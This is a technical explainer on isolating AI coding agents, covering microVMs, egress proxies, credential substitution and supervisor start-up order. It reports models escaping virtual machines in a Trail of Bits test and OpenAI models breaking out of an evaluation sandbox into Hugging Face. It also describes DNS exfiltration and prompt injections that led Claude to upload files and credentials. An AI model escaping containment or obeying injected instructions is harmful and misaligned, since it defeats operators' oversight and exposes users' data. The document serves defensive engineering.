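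SideKernel is a microVM sandbox for Macs that is meant to address the complaints he collected. One command starts a new virtual machine using Apple's Virtualization framework, with Claude Code installed and the current folder shared. A small program inside the guest mounts the folder and makes any network port the agent opens available on the Mac. The developer can paste images into the agent's session and approve the transfer of a file from elsewhere on the disk.

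Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products on 23 yes-or-no tests of built-in features, such as whether installed packages survive a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12. He took the tests from the same complaints that had guided SideKernel's design and ran them himself, so SideKernel was likely to score high, a bias he acknowledges.

None of the tests measured security, start-up time or memory use. SideKernel is argued to be secure because an agent would have to break out of the virtual machine to reach the Mac, but nobody has formally reviewed the code. SideKernel also keeps no log of what the agent does. Some of its convenience features weaken the isolation. The agent can alter or delete anything in the shared folder, and a malicious agent could offer a harmful service on a port that SideKernel automatically opens on the Mac.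 A save command carries installed software and settings over into later sandboxes, so a developer who runs it after a compromised session may preserve the attacker's changes.

SideKernel runs Linux inside the virtual machine, which makes it unsuitable for testing native Mac applications. A sandbox based on Seatbelt doesn't have that problem.

### Airlock

SideKernel trusts the Mac it runs on, whereas Airlock, by Abdollahi and colleagues, assumes that the host's operating system may be hostile and that the agent may take over its virtual machine's kernel. Airlock puts the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines. The processor and its firmware protect each machine's memory from the host and from the other machine, except for a small region that the two machines share.

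The agent's virtual machine has no direct access to a disk or network. When the agent opens a file, its kernel places the request in the shared region. The supervisor's virtual machine checks the request against the file policy, opens the file if the policy allows it, and returns the result. Network connections work the same way. Even an agent with full control of its own kernel can therefore reach only the files and addresses that the policy allows. The supervisor can also copy its log to an outside ledger that accepts only new entries. An attacker who later took over the supervisor could add false entries but could not change the old ones undetected.

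Airlock relies on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, which no processor on sale supported when Abdollahi and colleagues built their prototype. They therefore measured its speed on a small development board that imitates the missing features in software. On 12 agent tasks, each repeated six times, the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. More than 70% of that time was spent waiting for the model, so the overall figure understates the slowdown in local work, which took a third longer, rising from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. With the outside ledger, the average total was 95.0 seconds.

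File access was at most 14% slower in most tests. But when a program waited for each small write to reach the disk before continuing, as databases often do, the delay grew to 2.5 times the original. Network-style transfers between the two virtual machines ran at half speed or less. A job that runs a database for its tests would probably slow down by more than the 7% average.

Abdollahi and colleagues base their security claims on an analysis of the design and report no attempt to break it. They exclude physical attacks, attacks that only stop the system from working, and misuse of services that the policy allows. Some hidden signalling between the agent and a hostile host remains possible. A bug in how the supervisor's virtual machine processes the agent's requests could also defeat the policy.

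### The designs compared

The figures below come from different machines and workloads, so only large differences between them mean much. If a cell has no figure, none of the works named here reports a first-hand measurement.

| Design | What the job can attack directly | Start-up time | Memory cost | Compatibility | Code that must still work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel rules alone, as in *Sandlock* | Most of the host's system calls | About 6 ms (May 2026) | No second kernel | Ordinary Linux programs; Linux 6.12 or later | Host kernel, launcher, small supervisor |
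| Container | About 300 host system calls | About 250 ms with Docker (*Sandlock*, May 2026) | About 0.49 GB per job, including the job (from Huang and colleagues, September 2026) | Most Linux software | Host kernel, container runtime |
| gVisor | The Sentry's roughly 200 calls | No figure | No figure | Most Linux software, with some exceptions; slower file access | Sentry, Gofer, the host code behind about 70 calls |
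| Firecracker microVM | KVM and a few devices | Low hundreds of ms (2020) | About 1.95 GB per job, including the job (from Huang and colleagues, September 2026) | Linux software; no direct use of graphics processors | KVM and the rest of the host kernel, Firecracker, processor |
| Full virtual machine with QEMU | KVM and many devices | No figure | Highest of DeepSeek's options | Complete operating systems, including Android | KVM and the rest of the host kernel, QEMU and its libraries, processor |
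| SideKernel | Apple's virtual devices, the shared folder, opened ports | No figure | No figure | Linux tools on a Mac; no native Mac applications | macOS, Apple's framework, SideKernel |
| Airlock | Two devices run by the supervisor's virtual machine, and the firmware | No figure | 1 GB for each supervisor in the prototype (November 2026) | Existing agents, on Arm processors that support it | Processor, firmware, the supervisor's whole virtual machine |
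| WebAssembly | Functions that the host supplies | No figure | No figure | Only software compiled for it | WebAssembly runtime, supplied functions |

If the company used Airlock for every job with the prototype's memory setting, the supervisors alone would use 500 GB of memory. That setting comes from experiments that divided 3 GB between one agent and its supervisor, so a supervisor may need less.

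### Whether a virtual machine is enough

AI models that can find software flaws have cast doubt on security engineers' long-held view that a virtual machine is sufficient for code they don't trust. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could identify and exploit weaknesses placed for them in SandboxEscapeBench, a test of containers from March 2026. None solved the kernel-level cases, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*.

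Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026) describes a harder test. The security company asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from a QEMU virtual machine on a Linux workstation, and counted three escapes. That count is slightly high, because the first attempt crashed the host without completing the escape. It used a flaw in the host's kernel that had become public a few weeks earlier. After the tester updated the kernel, the agent escaped through flaws in the library that connects the virtual machine to the network. The fixes for those flaws had not yet been released for his version of Linux.

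He then built the newest versions of QEMU and that library, with as few features as possible. Over about 12 hours, the agent found several previously unreported flaws. It combined three of them with a flaw that was still unpatched in his version of Linux, and escaped again. Faster updates would have prevented the first two results but probably not the third. Trail of Bits concludes that an ordinary virtual machine can no longer contain an agent with these skills.

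The test favoured the agent in some ways. The tester told it to break out, let it do anything inside the virtual machine, and restarted the computer when it crashed. The agent also ran outside the virtual machine, where it could examine the host. A job at the example company could do much less of this, and a crash would interrupt nine other jobs, which ought to draw attention. But an attacker could develop the escape on his own computer and deliver it in a package that a job installs.

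Trail of Bits also ran the agent against Firecracker. The agent locked up the host through kernel flaws already fixed in the newest version of Linux, but it didn't escape. Trail of Bits thinks it might have with more time. Edera replies that Firecracker still exposes KVM, which every virtual machine on the host shares, and that a safer design would take the Linux kernel out of the boundary. Edera's own product does this, so the company has a commercial interest in the argument. The lock-up does support the narrower point that simulating fewer devices doesn't protect KVM. For the example company, such an attack would stop ten jobs even if nothing escaped.

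Other engineers respond by adding layers. Red Hat (2026) ran two attacks in July against three versions of the same agent setup. With only a Kata virtual machine, one attack sent secrets from the agent's environment to a server standing in for the attacker in the same cluster, because nothing filtered the network traffic. With only NVIDIA's OpenShell, that attack failed, but the other used a known kernel flaw to change a file from one container that another container read. With OpenShell inside the virtual machine, both attacks failed. Red Hat also warns that an attacker could in theory use such a flaw to alter OpenShell's supervisor if the attacker's code and the supervisor share a kernel.

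Red Hat sells the virtual machine product and chose one attack to suit each layer. Neither attack targeted the virtual machine itself, so the result doesn't directly address Trail of Bits's point. It does show that a separate kernel can't replace limits on the network.

The Trail of Bits test is better evidence for layers. The agent found a flaw in the host's print server, but AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program may open, kept it from reading the file it needed. It also found a flaw in QEMU's display code but couldn't use it because the tester had turned the display off. Each restriction blocked one route, but the agent still found another. It started with full freedom inside the guest, so rules there might have forced it to find one more flaw. Giving an agent root inside a virtual machine is convenient, but it gives up that advantage.

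Layers therefore make an escape slower and easier to notice, but nobody has shown that they stop an agent this capable. Airlock is designed to keep enforcing its policy even if both the agent's kernel and the host are compromised, but it has yet to be built in hardware and attacked by independent testers. Until then, operators can take the practical measures that Trail of Bits recommends: installing kernel updates quickly, using a virtual machine monitor that emulates few devices, such as Firecracker, removing unneeded access, monitoring the agent, limiting how long it runs and starting each run in a clean environment.

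### Choosing a design

Four questions, in this order, settle most cases:

1. Who wrote the code that will run? Staff can run code that they wrote and reviewed in an ordinary container. Commands written by a model and packages from strangers call for gVisor or a microVM.
2. Who shares the host? If the other jobs belong to different customers, or hold secrets that this job shouldn't see, each job needs its own kernel. If one developer's agent has the machine to itself, file and network rules may be enough. DeepSeek can run so many tasks in containers partly because they all belong to DeepSeek.
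3. What would a breach cost? Anthropic separates the chance of a failure from the damage that one could do, and expects the possible damage to grow as agents gain abilities and access. If an escape would expose customer data or the update channel, add policy rules inside the virtual machine and keep valuable credentials off the host. If the agent is also skilled at finding flaws, give it a host that runs nothing else and that the company can erase.
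4. Where must the agent run? A rented server that doesn't allow virtual machines can still run gVisor. A job that needs a graphics processor or Android needs a fuller virtual machine than Firecracker provides. Work on native Mac applications needs Seatbelt, or a separate Mac if the earlier answers call for stronger isolation.

Based on the first three answers, the example company should give each job a separate kernel. Its hosts run Linux and the tests need no special hardware, so it should use Firecracker and apply the file and system-call rules inside each guest. It should plan for about 20 GB of memory per host at DeepSeek's density, and up to 40 GB if all ten jobs reach their limits at once. If it later uses an agent to search its own software for vulnerabilities, that agent should run on a different host from the billing jobs.

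## Limiting network access and credentials

A job in its own virtual machine can still send the billing program's source code to a stranger if its network connection allows it, and it can misuse any password or key it can read. Operators use an egress proxy to limit where the job can send data, and they keep real keys outside the sandbox so the job can't read them.

### Why proxy settings enforce nothing by themselves

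Many programs look for a proxy's address in environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY, which are named values that a process receives when it starts. The download tool curl and most libraries for calling web services read these variables. But this is only a convention, and any program, including an installation script written by a stranger, can ignore the variables and open a connection itself in a few lines of code.

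The variables therefore help cooperative programs find the proxy, but a separate control has to block programs that ignore them. In Claude Managed Agents, Pluto Security found the proxy's address copied into ten variables so that different programs would pick it up. Removing the variables didn't give the sandbox open access, because it still couldn't look up internet names and a firewall blocked direct connections.

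### How a connection passes through the proxy

Suppose the billing job downloads the new library from the package registry. The request goes through five steps:

1. The job sends the request to the proxy, because the sandbox has no other route out and can't look up names itself.
2. The proxy checks which job sent it.
3. The proxy compares the destination with that job's list and refuses anything that isn't on it.
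4. If the policy calls for inspection, the proxy reads the request and checks what the job is asking the registry to do.
5. The proxy logs its decision and forwards or refuses the request.

Designs differ in how they block other routes out of the sandbox. *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents under strict security rules, uses a firewall rule that rejects any traffic from the agent's user account that bypasses the proxy, including traffic from programs the agent launches. Before each run, probes test whether the rule can be bypassed, for example by using numeric addresses and unusual ports. *Tracekit Box* goes further and gives its microVM no network card, so it doesn't depend on a correctly written firewall rule. Traffic can leave only through vsock, a channel between a virtual machine and its host.

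Name lookups need the same restrictions as other traffic. The domain name system (DNS) translates names into numeric addresses, and a query about a name eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. A job can therefore send data out by hiding it in the name it looks up. *Tracekit Box* cites a case that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which an agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through DNS because the network filter didn't cover it. If the proxy does the lookups, it should check each name against the job's list before looking it up.

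The proxy has to identify which job sent each request because ten jobs share each host, and some may have wider permissions than others. In *Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running several coding agents on one machine, a sandbox can see the other agents' connection points, so every connection must present a random token that belongs to one sandbox. Managed Agents also uses a token, which any process in the sandbox can read. Its proxy refused the token when Pluto Security tried it from another container. But the token contained the full list of allowed hosts, which would show a hostile job where it could send data. Pluto Security suggests using a token that carries no readable information.

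Checking a connection's destination is difficult because firewalls usually filter numeric addresses, which large sites change often. *Caging the Agents*, whose deployment filters by address, reports that the address lists need regular updates for this reason. A proxy can match names instead, but a name's owner can point it at any address, including one on the company's private network or that of the cloud metadata service, from which a rented server can often obtain credentials. The proxy should look up the name once, refuse private and metadata addresses, and connect to the same address it checked, because the owner could give a different answer to a second lookup.

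A long list of allowed domains can also undo much of the benefit. *Permission Denied* allows 205 domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, that default list includes every subdomain of amazonaws.com, where any Amazon customer, including an attacker, can store files.

The proxy must decrypt web traffic to inspect it, because most of it is encrypted with TLS and the proxy can otherwise see little more than the server's name. The proxy presents its own certificate to the job, decrypts the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real destination. This breaks programs that accept only one particular certificate, and it lets whoever runs the proxy read everything the job sends. By default, Tracekit Box decrypts only the connections where it has to insert a key.

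### Keeping real keys outside the sandbox

Suppose the billing tests call a payment company's test service, which requires a key. If the host supervisor put the key in the sandbox, any script in the new library could read it and send it elsewhere. *Caging the Agents* reports that an audit of its own agents found 12 such keys in a single shell start-up file.

Credential substitution avoids this. The supervisor gives the job a random string as a placeholder for the key, and the tests use it in their requests. The proxy checks that the request is going to the payment company, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. A script that steals the placeholder can't use it outside the sandbox. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment describes a similar arrangement, in which a proxy adds the key outside the agent's environment.

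The proxy has to restrict where it replaces the placeholder with the real key. Tracekit Box ties each key to exact host names and to one header, a labelled field at the top of a web request. It blocks the placeholder anywhere else in the traffic it reads. It also removes the real key from replies, since a service might send back what it received.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that authorises agents' tool calls, and ranks three defences against tools that bypass it. Checking the agent's configuration files is the weakest, followed by making the gateway the network's only exit. Credential substitution ranks highest, because a tool that bypasses the gateway still finds no keys. That ranking makes sense for protecting keys, but the company also wants to protect its source code, which has to be inside the sandbox. A tool with an open connection could send the code out without any key.

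*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports an experiment in which a sandbox, whose GitHub credential was held outside it, sent requests to three public services that return whatever they receive. None of the replies contained the credential, so the platform hadn't attached it to these requests. But all three services answered, so a hostile job could have sent them files.

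The same work scores threats by multiplying likelihood by impact. Moving credentials outside the sandbox lowers the score for finding a credential inside it from 20 to 4, but lowers the score for a connection with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements, not measured frequencies, but the small second reduction is plausible because a job that can't read a key can still use it through the proxy.

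The operator therefore has to limit what each key can do. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a separate GitHub proxy replaces a limited credential with the user's real one and serves programming requests only for repositories attached to the session. According to Anthropic's documentation in July 2026, the proxy accepted changes only to the session's current working branch, or line of development. By November, Anthropic stated in the documentation that the proxy didn't limit which branches a session could update, and referred customers to GitHub's branch protection. Customers who relied on the earlier restriction would need to replace it.

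Adding a key can also widen network access. According to the November documentation, sessions can reach the hosts listed for a key even when the network setting would block them. An assessor therefore has to read the list of keys as well as the list of domains.

### Tracekit Box

*Tracekit Box*, from October 2026, combines these controls with a signed record of each decision. The signer is a separate program on the host machine, and the job can't reach it. When a job requests a connection to a host on its list, the proxy looks up the name and checks the address. The signer then applies its own policy and signs the decision before the proxy connects. For a host that isn't on the list, the signer decides first, and then a person has up to two minutes to approve the connection. The proxy looks up the name only after the person approves.

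If the signer stops responding, the system blocks all later commands and connections. This prevents unrecorded activity, but if one signer served all ten jobs on a host, its failure could stop them all.

At the end of a job, the operator can export the records as a file that anyone can check for later changes. The check can't show that the records were true when signed. In all the published examples, the signer ran under the same user account as the program managing the sandboxes, so another process under that account could have signed false entries. Running the signer under a separate account, with a witness on another machine, would make forgery harder.

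All 13 end-to-end checks passed on a host running real microVMs, in 28.5 seconds including download and start-up. In one check, the job requested the cloud metadata address and the proxy refused within 0.08 seconds; in another, the job put a placeholder in the wrong header and the proxy blocked it. *Tracekit Box* does not report the proxy's capacity or the delay that signing adds to each connection, so the example company would have to time its own package installations.

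A demonstration run produced 102 signed records, including decisions on 7 commands and 39 connections. The signer allowed all 39 connections, but its default rules flagged every one for attention. A reviewer would learn little from a flag that appears on every connection, so the company would have to tune those rules.

Automated tests with malformed input found nine faults in the proxy, which the developers fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to another site while the log showed the approved one. A proxy that holds every job's keys is a valuable target, so its code needs as much scrutiny as the sandbox's.

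The checks were scripted, and nobody has yet reported putting a capable agent in Tracekit Box and telling it to escape. The system doesn't record what programs do inside the microVM or evaluate what a job sends to an allowed host. *Tracekit Box* gives the example of a public service for Go language packages, which fetches from whatever host a package's name specifies. A job could use that service to pass data to a host that isn't on its list of allowed hosts.

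### What an approved destination lets a job do

Claude Cowork's allowlist included api.anthropic.com, because the product has to call Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic, an outsider disclosed that an attacker could exploit this with a malicious file in a user's workspace. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to that account through a file-storage function at the same address. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the allowlist.

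Anthropic now suggests treating each entry in the allowlist as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows every function the domain offers. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations.

To fix the problem, Anthropic added a proxy that decrypts traffic to its API and accepts only requests carrying the session token issued to that virtual machine. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. The example company can make the same check from outside, since its egress proxy already identifies which job sent each request.

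Credential substitution alone would probably not have prevented the upload, because the attacker supplied a key. The proxy also has to refuse keys that the company didn't issue.

Anthropic also concludes that custom components are often the weakest. Its standard isolation software held up, but the Cowork proxy, which it wrote itself, failed. CNCF (2026), a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes reducing the amount of new code by building a network boundary from two established programs, NGINX to handle traffic and OpenTelemetry to keep records. But the Cowork proxy failed because its rule was too broad, and NGINX with the same rule would have allowed the same upload.

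An internal service can create the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation turned a permitted internal package service into a route to the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company says its new controls should prevent the compromise of one job or supporting service from opening the internet by itself. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) offers more specific rules, which the example company could apply to a mirror, its own copy of a public package registry:

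- **Restrict the mirror's own reach.** It should be able to contact only the registries it copies, so that an attacker who takes it over doesn't gain the whole internet.
- **Block unused functions.** Jobs only need to download packages. The mirror should refuse their requests to change settings, renew access tokens or use administrative functions, and it should refuse uploads too.
- **Watch its traffic.** Normal use consists of short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed. Long connections, large outgoing transfers, repeated requests for missing packages and any administrative request deserve an alert.
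- **Treat it as internet-facing.** Jobs run strangers' code, so the mirror needs security updates as promptly as a public website does.

### Limits that ignore apparent intent

A narrow allowlist also helps when the user seems to want the harmful action. In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, for example, an emailed prompt led Claude to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The prompt also told Claude to encode the credentials file first, which could defeat a simple filter that searched outgoing text for keys.

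All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result shows how reliably that prompt worked, not how often such attacks succeed in general. On a public test of prompt injection, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, and the success rate rose to 5 or 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to its defences. The attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, and Anthropic doesn't name the model in its exercise. Still, the large gap fits Anthropic's explanation that its defences inside the model rely on what the user appears to want, and here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given that script would have done the same.

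A proxy that blocks unlisted addresses doesn't need to detect whether a user has been deceived, which software can't do reliably. But it also blocks honest users who need a new destination. Asking the user to approve the connection would again leave the decision to someone who might have been deceived. The example company should instead have a second person review the request and change the job's list of allowed addresses through the control plane.

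### Hosts that the provider adds

A company that rents its sandboxes may not control the whole allowlist. In April 2026, Pluto Security set up a Managed Agents environment that allowed only api.github.com, then read the list in the proxy token. The list contained six more hosts: Anthropic's main and test APIs, an internal package store, the error-reporting service Sentry, and two addresses for Statsig, which controls product features. The settings the customer could retrieve didn't show these six hosts.

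The provider adds such hosts because it needs error reports and usage data, and because the sandbox needs some of the provider's services to run. In a later guide, Pluto Security calls the wider access expected, but advises customers to account for it in their threat models and compliance records. One of the added hosts was api.anthropic.com, the same address through which files had left Cowork, so an assessor has reason to ask whether the same upload would work in Managed Agents. The proxy there might prevent it by checking the key.

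A November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* states that the limited setting allows no hosts unless the customer adds some. Anthropic may have removed the extra hosts, or the statement may cover only the customer's own choices. An optional setting for package managers adds 36 named hosts, and Anthropic can change that list. The "None" label for Claude Code's cloud sessions could also mislead, because in July that setting still left the connection to Anthropic's API and the GitHub proxy working.

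An assessor should ask the provider for the complete list of allowed hosts and test it from inside a sandbox. The assessor should also ask for notice of changes, because a provider that can add a host remotely can widen every customer's network access at once.

### A network policy for the billing job

The example company runs its own hosts, so it can keep the billing job's list short:

| Destination | What the job may do | How the proxy handles keys |
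|---|---|---|
| The company's package mirror | Download packages | Adds a read-only key |
| The payment company's test service | Send test payments | Replaces the placeholder and refuses any other key |
| The AI model's API | Nothing | None needed, because the harness calls the model from outside |
| Private and metadata addresses | Nothing | Refuses and logs the request |
| Every other address | Nothing | Refuses and logs the request |

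Running the harness outside the sandbox helps here because the job doesn't need the kind of access that exposed Cowork's files. A hostile script could still hide source code in the description of a test payment. The proxy accepts only the company's key, so the code would go to the company's test account, and an attacker would need access to that account to read it.

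## Starting and running jobs under a supervisor

The billing job's file, system-call and network rules protect the company only if they are in force before the job's first command runs. The host supervisor therefore has to follow the same order of steps each time it starts a job, including when it restarts one after a failure or restores one from a saved copy.

### The start-up sequence

The example company's host supervisor takes seven steps for each new job:

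1. It authenticates the request. The supervisor checks that the control plane signed the job description and that it hasn't already run the same one. Without this check, any program that could reach the supervisor's network port could start jobs. If the supervisor created the sandbox first and checked afterwards, a stranger could use up the host's memory with invalid requests.
2. It creates an empty sandbox, in this case a microVM, from an image that the company has approved. Reusing the previous job's sandbox would save time, but the new job would inherit anything left behind, such as altered programs.
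3. It limits memory, disk space, processes and network connections. If the network rules took effect a second after the first command, a script could open a connection in that second, and some firewalls let open connections continue.
4. It attaches the project copy. If it skipped this step, the agent might find an empty directory, write something new there and report success. If it attached the files before setting a disk limit, one huge repository could fill the host's disk and stop nine other jobs.
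5. It drops the privileges that it needed for attaching files. If it drops them too early, it can't attach the files. If it drops them too late, any process that has already started keeps the extra authority.
6. It starts the guest supervisor, which will launch the job's commands. A company that kept its harness in the sandbox would start it at this point. Every later process inherits the limits already in force, so a limit missing here is missing for the whole job.
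7. It confirms readiness. The supervisor waits for the guest supervisor to respond, then has it attempt one forbidden connection and one forbidden write. Without a readiness check, the harness may send commands to a sandbox that isn't listening, and the model may abandon a good plan because of the errors. The two forbidden actions can reveal a limit that the supervisor logged but never applied.

The egress proxy should start replacing placeholders with real keys only after the seventh step. If any step fails, the supervisor should delete the sandbox and record which step failed. Without that record, the failure could go unnoticed. For example, customers of Lambda MicroVMs, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, can add a start-up routine called a run hook. If the hook fails or times out, the microVM may shut down without reaching the running state. AWS warns customers to handle such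 errors themselves "to avoid silent failures".

### Project settings that ran before the user agreed

The three flaws that let Claude Code run code before the user had consented all came from performing steps in the wrong order. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw of this kind in versions before 1.0.111. Starting Claude Code in a hostile folder was enough to run the project's code.

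According to Check Point, a security company whose researchers reported this flaw and a related one, a project's settings could also redirect Claude Code's traffic to another server before the user consented, exposing the user's API key. In a workspace shared by a team, an attacker with one stolen key could read, change or delete the shared files. Delaying only the project's commands until after the prompt would not have protected the key, because changing the server address was enough to expose it.

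The problem returned after those reports. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83. These versions checked whether the user trusted the folder, but relied on a file inside the repository to identify the folder. An attacker who knew or guessed a folder that the user had already trusted could make Claude Code skip the trust prompt. The range of affected versions suggests that an update introduced the flaw, so developers need to retest the start-up order after every release.

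Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening for local connections the way they would treat requests from the internet. The example company's jobs have no trust prompt, so its supervisor should treat every project as hostile throughout the job and take the job's settings only from the signed job description.

### The guest supervisor as the first process

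Outsiders have found the same guest supervisor in two of Anthropic's hosted products. In October 2025, cw00h's *Peeking Inside Claude Code on the Web's Sandbox* examined the browser version of Claude Code a day after its release. In April 2026, Pluto Security examined Managed Agents. In both, the first process in the sandbox was a program called process_api, running under gVisor. Both observations were made from inside the sandboxes, and Anthropic may have changed either product since.

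When a Linux process ends before the programs it started, the first process, which always has the number 1, normally adopts these orphans. It also has to collect each orphan's exit status, because a finished process stays in the kernel's table until its parent does so. If the billing tests started 20 background programs on each run and abandoned them, and the guest supervisor never collected their exit statuses, the job would reach its limit of 200 processes after ten runs and could start nothing more.

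If the first process dies, the job dies too. In a container, the kernel kills every other process in the same process-ID namespace, and in a virtual machine, the guest kernel stops. The guest supervisor should therefore be a small program that does little beyond starting processes, passing on their output and cleaning up after them.

Process_api appears to receive its instructions over the network. Pluto Security found that it listened on port 2024 and supported WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open. One of its start-up options blocks connections from inside the sandbox. When the testers tried to connect from inside, process_api accepted the connection and immediately dropped it, which they took to mean that only authorised harnesses may use the port.

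Such a block matters even though the agent can already run commands. Without it, a script in the billing project could send the guest supervisor a request to start a process. The request would bypass the harness and be missing from the session log, and the new process might get the guest supervisor's privileges instead of the job's.

Pluto Security also saw a 16 GB memory limit among the options. cw00h guessed that process_api enforces resource limits through cgroups and watches for processes that run out of memory. Neither account shows whether the limit applies to each command or to all of them together. If the only limit covers the whole sandbox, the kernel could kill the guest supervisor when a test uses too much memory. The example company allows each job 4 GB, so its guest supervisor could limit the commands to 3.5 GB and keep the rest for itself and the guest kernel. The kernel would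 then kill the runaway test at 3.5 GB, and the model would receive an ordinary error.

cw00h guesses that the same interface can attach to a process that is already running. A harness needs this when its connection breaks. Suppose the billing tests take 20 minutes and the connection drops after 15. A harness that can reattach gives the guest supervisor the process's identifier and the position of the last output it received, and the guest supervisor sends the rest. Without reattachment, the harness has to run the tests again, while the first run may still be changing the same files. The guest supervisor has to cap how much output it stores, since a hostile program could print until memory ran out.

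### Starting from a snapshot

A supervisor can avoid most of the start-up work by restoring a snapshot, as Lambda MicroVMs does (InfoQ, 2026). The customer uploads the program with instructions for building its environment. The service starts the program once and saves the microVM's memory and disk, and every later microVM resumes from that saved state.

If the customer turns on a readiness check, AWS waits for the program to report that it is ready before saving the snapshot. Otherwise the snapshot may contain a half-started program, and every microVM restored from it will begin in that state. A snapshot also includes background programs and scheduled tasks, according to AWS's *Working with snapshots*, so anything accidentally left running during the build will run in every job.

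Saving a machine's memory in a snapshot creates two problems, which *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) treats separately. The snapshot can write a cryptographic key to a file, where anyone with access to the file can read it. Starting several machines from the same snapshot can also make them produce the same supposedly unique value. The paper presents a way for a program to mark memory that the system should wipe when it suspends the machine, and a way to notify the machine that it is a copy.

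Suppose the company builds a snapshot on the first of the month and restores ten jobs from it on the 21st:

| What is out of date | What can go wrong | What the supervisor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The guest may be 20 days behind, so it rejects newer certificates and accepts expired ones | Set the time from the host |
| Random-number state | All ten jobs may generate the same "random" values | Add fresh randomness to every generator |
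| Keys and identifiers | Jobs share a token, or hold one that has expired | Issue new ones to each job |
| Caches | The job installs an old library version, or connects to an address that has changed | Clear them, or check their age |
| Open connections | The program waits for replies on a connection that no longer exists | Close and reopen them |

It also makes sense to do the work in the table's order. Before it opens new encrypted connections, the guest needs a correct clock to check certificates and fresh randomness to generate keys.

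Duplicate random values can cause problems in ordinary software as well as in encryption. If the billing tests label each test payment with a random identifier, ten restored jobs could all send the same identifier. The payment service might treat nine of the payments as duplicates and ignore them, and the engineer would see test failures unrelated to her change.

A virtual machine can receive a signal that it has been copied or restored. The UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies this signal as a random 128-bit number that the machine can read and that changes with each copy or restore. When the number changes, Linux refreshes the kernel's random-number generator. But Chalios (2022) pointed out in *#snapsafe* that random-number generators inside other programs, and identifiers created before the copy, stay the same in every copy.

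The signal can also arrive late. *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024), a FOSDEM slide deck by Amazon engineers, calls the mechanism "slightly racy" because the kernel has to handle a notification before it refreshes the random number generator. A program that asks for a random number before that may get the same one as its copies.

The supervisor can close this gap by running job commands only after the refresh is complete. The run hook on Lambda MicroVMs suits this because a microVM enters the running state only after the hook succeeds. AWS recommends using the hook to reset anything that should be unique. Programs that get random numbers from the kernel need no further changes, but those that use OpenSSL, a common encryption library, need a version adapted for snapshots.

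Suspended jobs need similar treatment when they resume. AWS's *MicrovmHooks* provides a separate resume hook, with a timeout that the customer can set between 1 and 60 seconds. A token may well have expired while the job was suspended. The proxy token that Pluto Security decoded in Managed Agents was valid for exactly four hours, so a job that resumed the next morning would need a new one.

Restoring an old snapshot also restores old software. If the company fixes a flaw in its guest supervisor but keeps using a snapshot taken before the fix, every restored job runs the flawed version from memory, even if the fixed file is on the disk. The company should rebuild the snapshot after each security fix and delete the old one. It should also build snapshots before adding any project files or keys, so that one job's data can't turn up in another's memory.

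### Where the harness runs

The harness can run inside the sandbox, on the host beside it, or as a separate service on other machines. Anthropic has used all three placements and has moved the harness out of the sandbox in two products.

The first version of Claude Cowork kept the harness, which Anthropic calls the agent loop, inside the virtual machine. Claude ran there as an ordinary Linux user, and no program outside was allowed to exempt a command from the sandbox. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork became unusable, because the part that talked to the user was inside it. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and left the agent's code in the virtual machine, so Claude can now respond when the virtual machine fails and help the user find out why.

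Anthropic says the move had minimal effect on security because the virtual machine still enforces file and network limits on the code. That is a reasonable claim about the code, but the loop lost a layer of protection because it now runs on the user's own computer, where it reads whatever the code prints. A flaw in how it handles that text could give an attacker the user's access to files, rather than only the virtual machine's access as before. Anthropic reports no test of this risk.

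Managed Agents moved its harness to a separate service, partly to make failures easier to diagnose. When everything ran in one container, a bug in the harness, a lost network message and a failed container all looked the same from outside. To investigate, engineers had to open a shell in the container, which in practice they couldn't do because it often held customers' data. The old harness was also built to work with files in its own container, so a customer who wanted Claude to work inside a private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness there.

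The new design was also faster. Anthropic reports that the median wait for a session's first output fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, a measure of the slowest sessions, by more than 90%, but it gives no times in seconds. Much of the gain came from sessions where the model no longer had to wait for a container before starting. A coding job almost always needs a sandbox, so the example company should expect a smaller improvement, perhaps from starting the sandbox while the model reads the request.

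The single container let the harness edit files with direct system calls, and nobody had to design an interface between services. After the split, each edit became a message that could arrive late or get lost.

| Placement | If the sandbox fails | What a flaw in the harness can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the sandbox | The conversation stops too | Whatever the sandbox contains, including any key for calling the model |
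| On the host | The model can report the failure | The host, and possibly the other nine jobs |
| Separate service | The model can ask for a sandbox on another host | Every session that the service handles |

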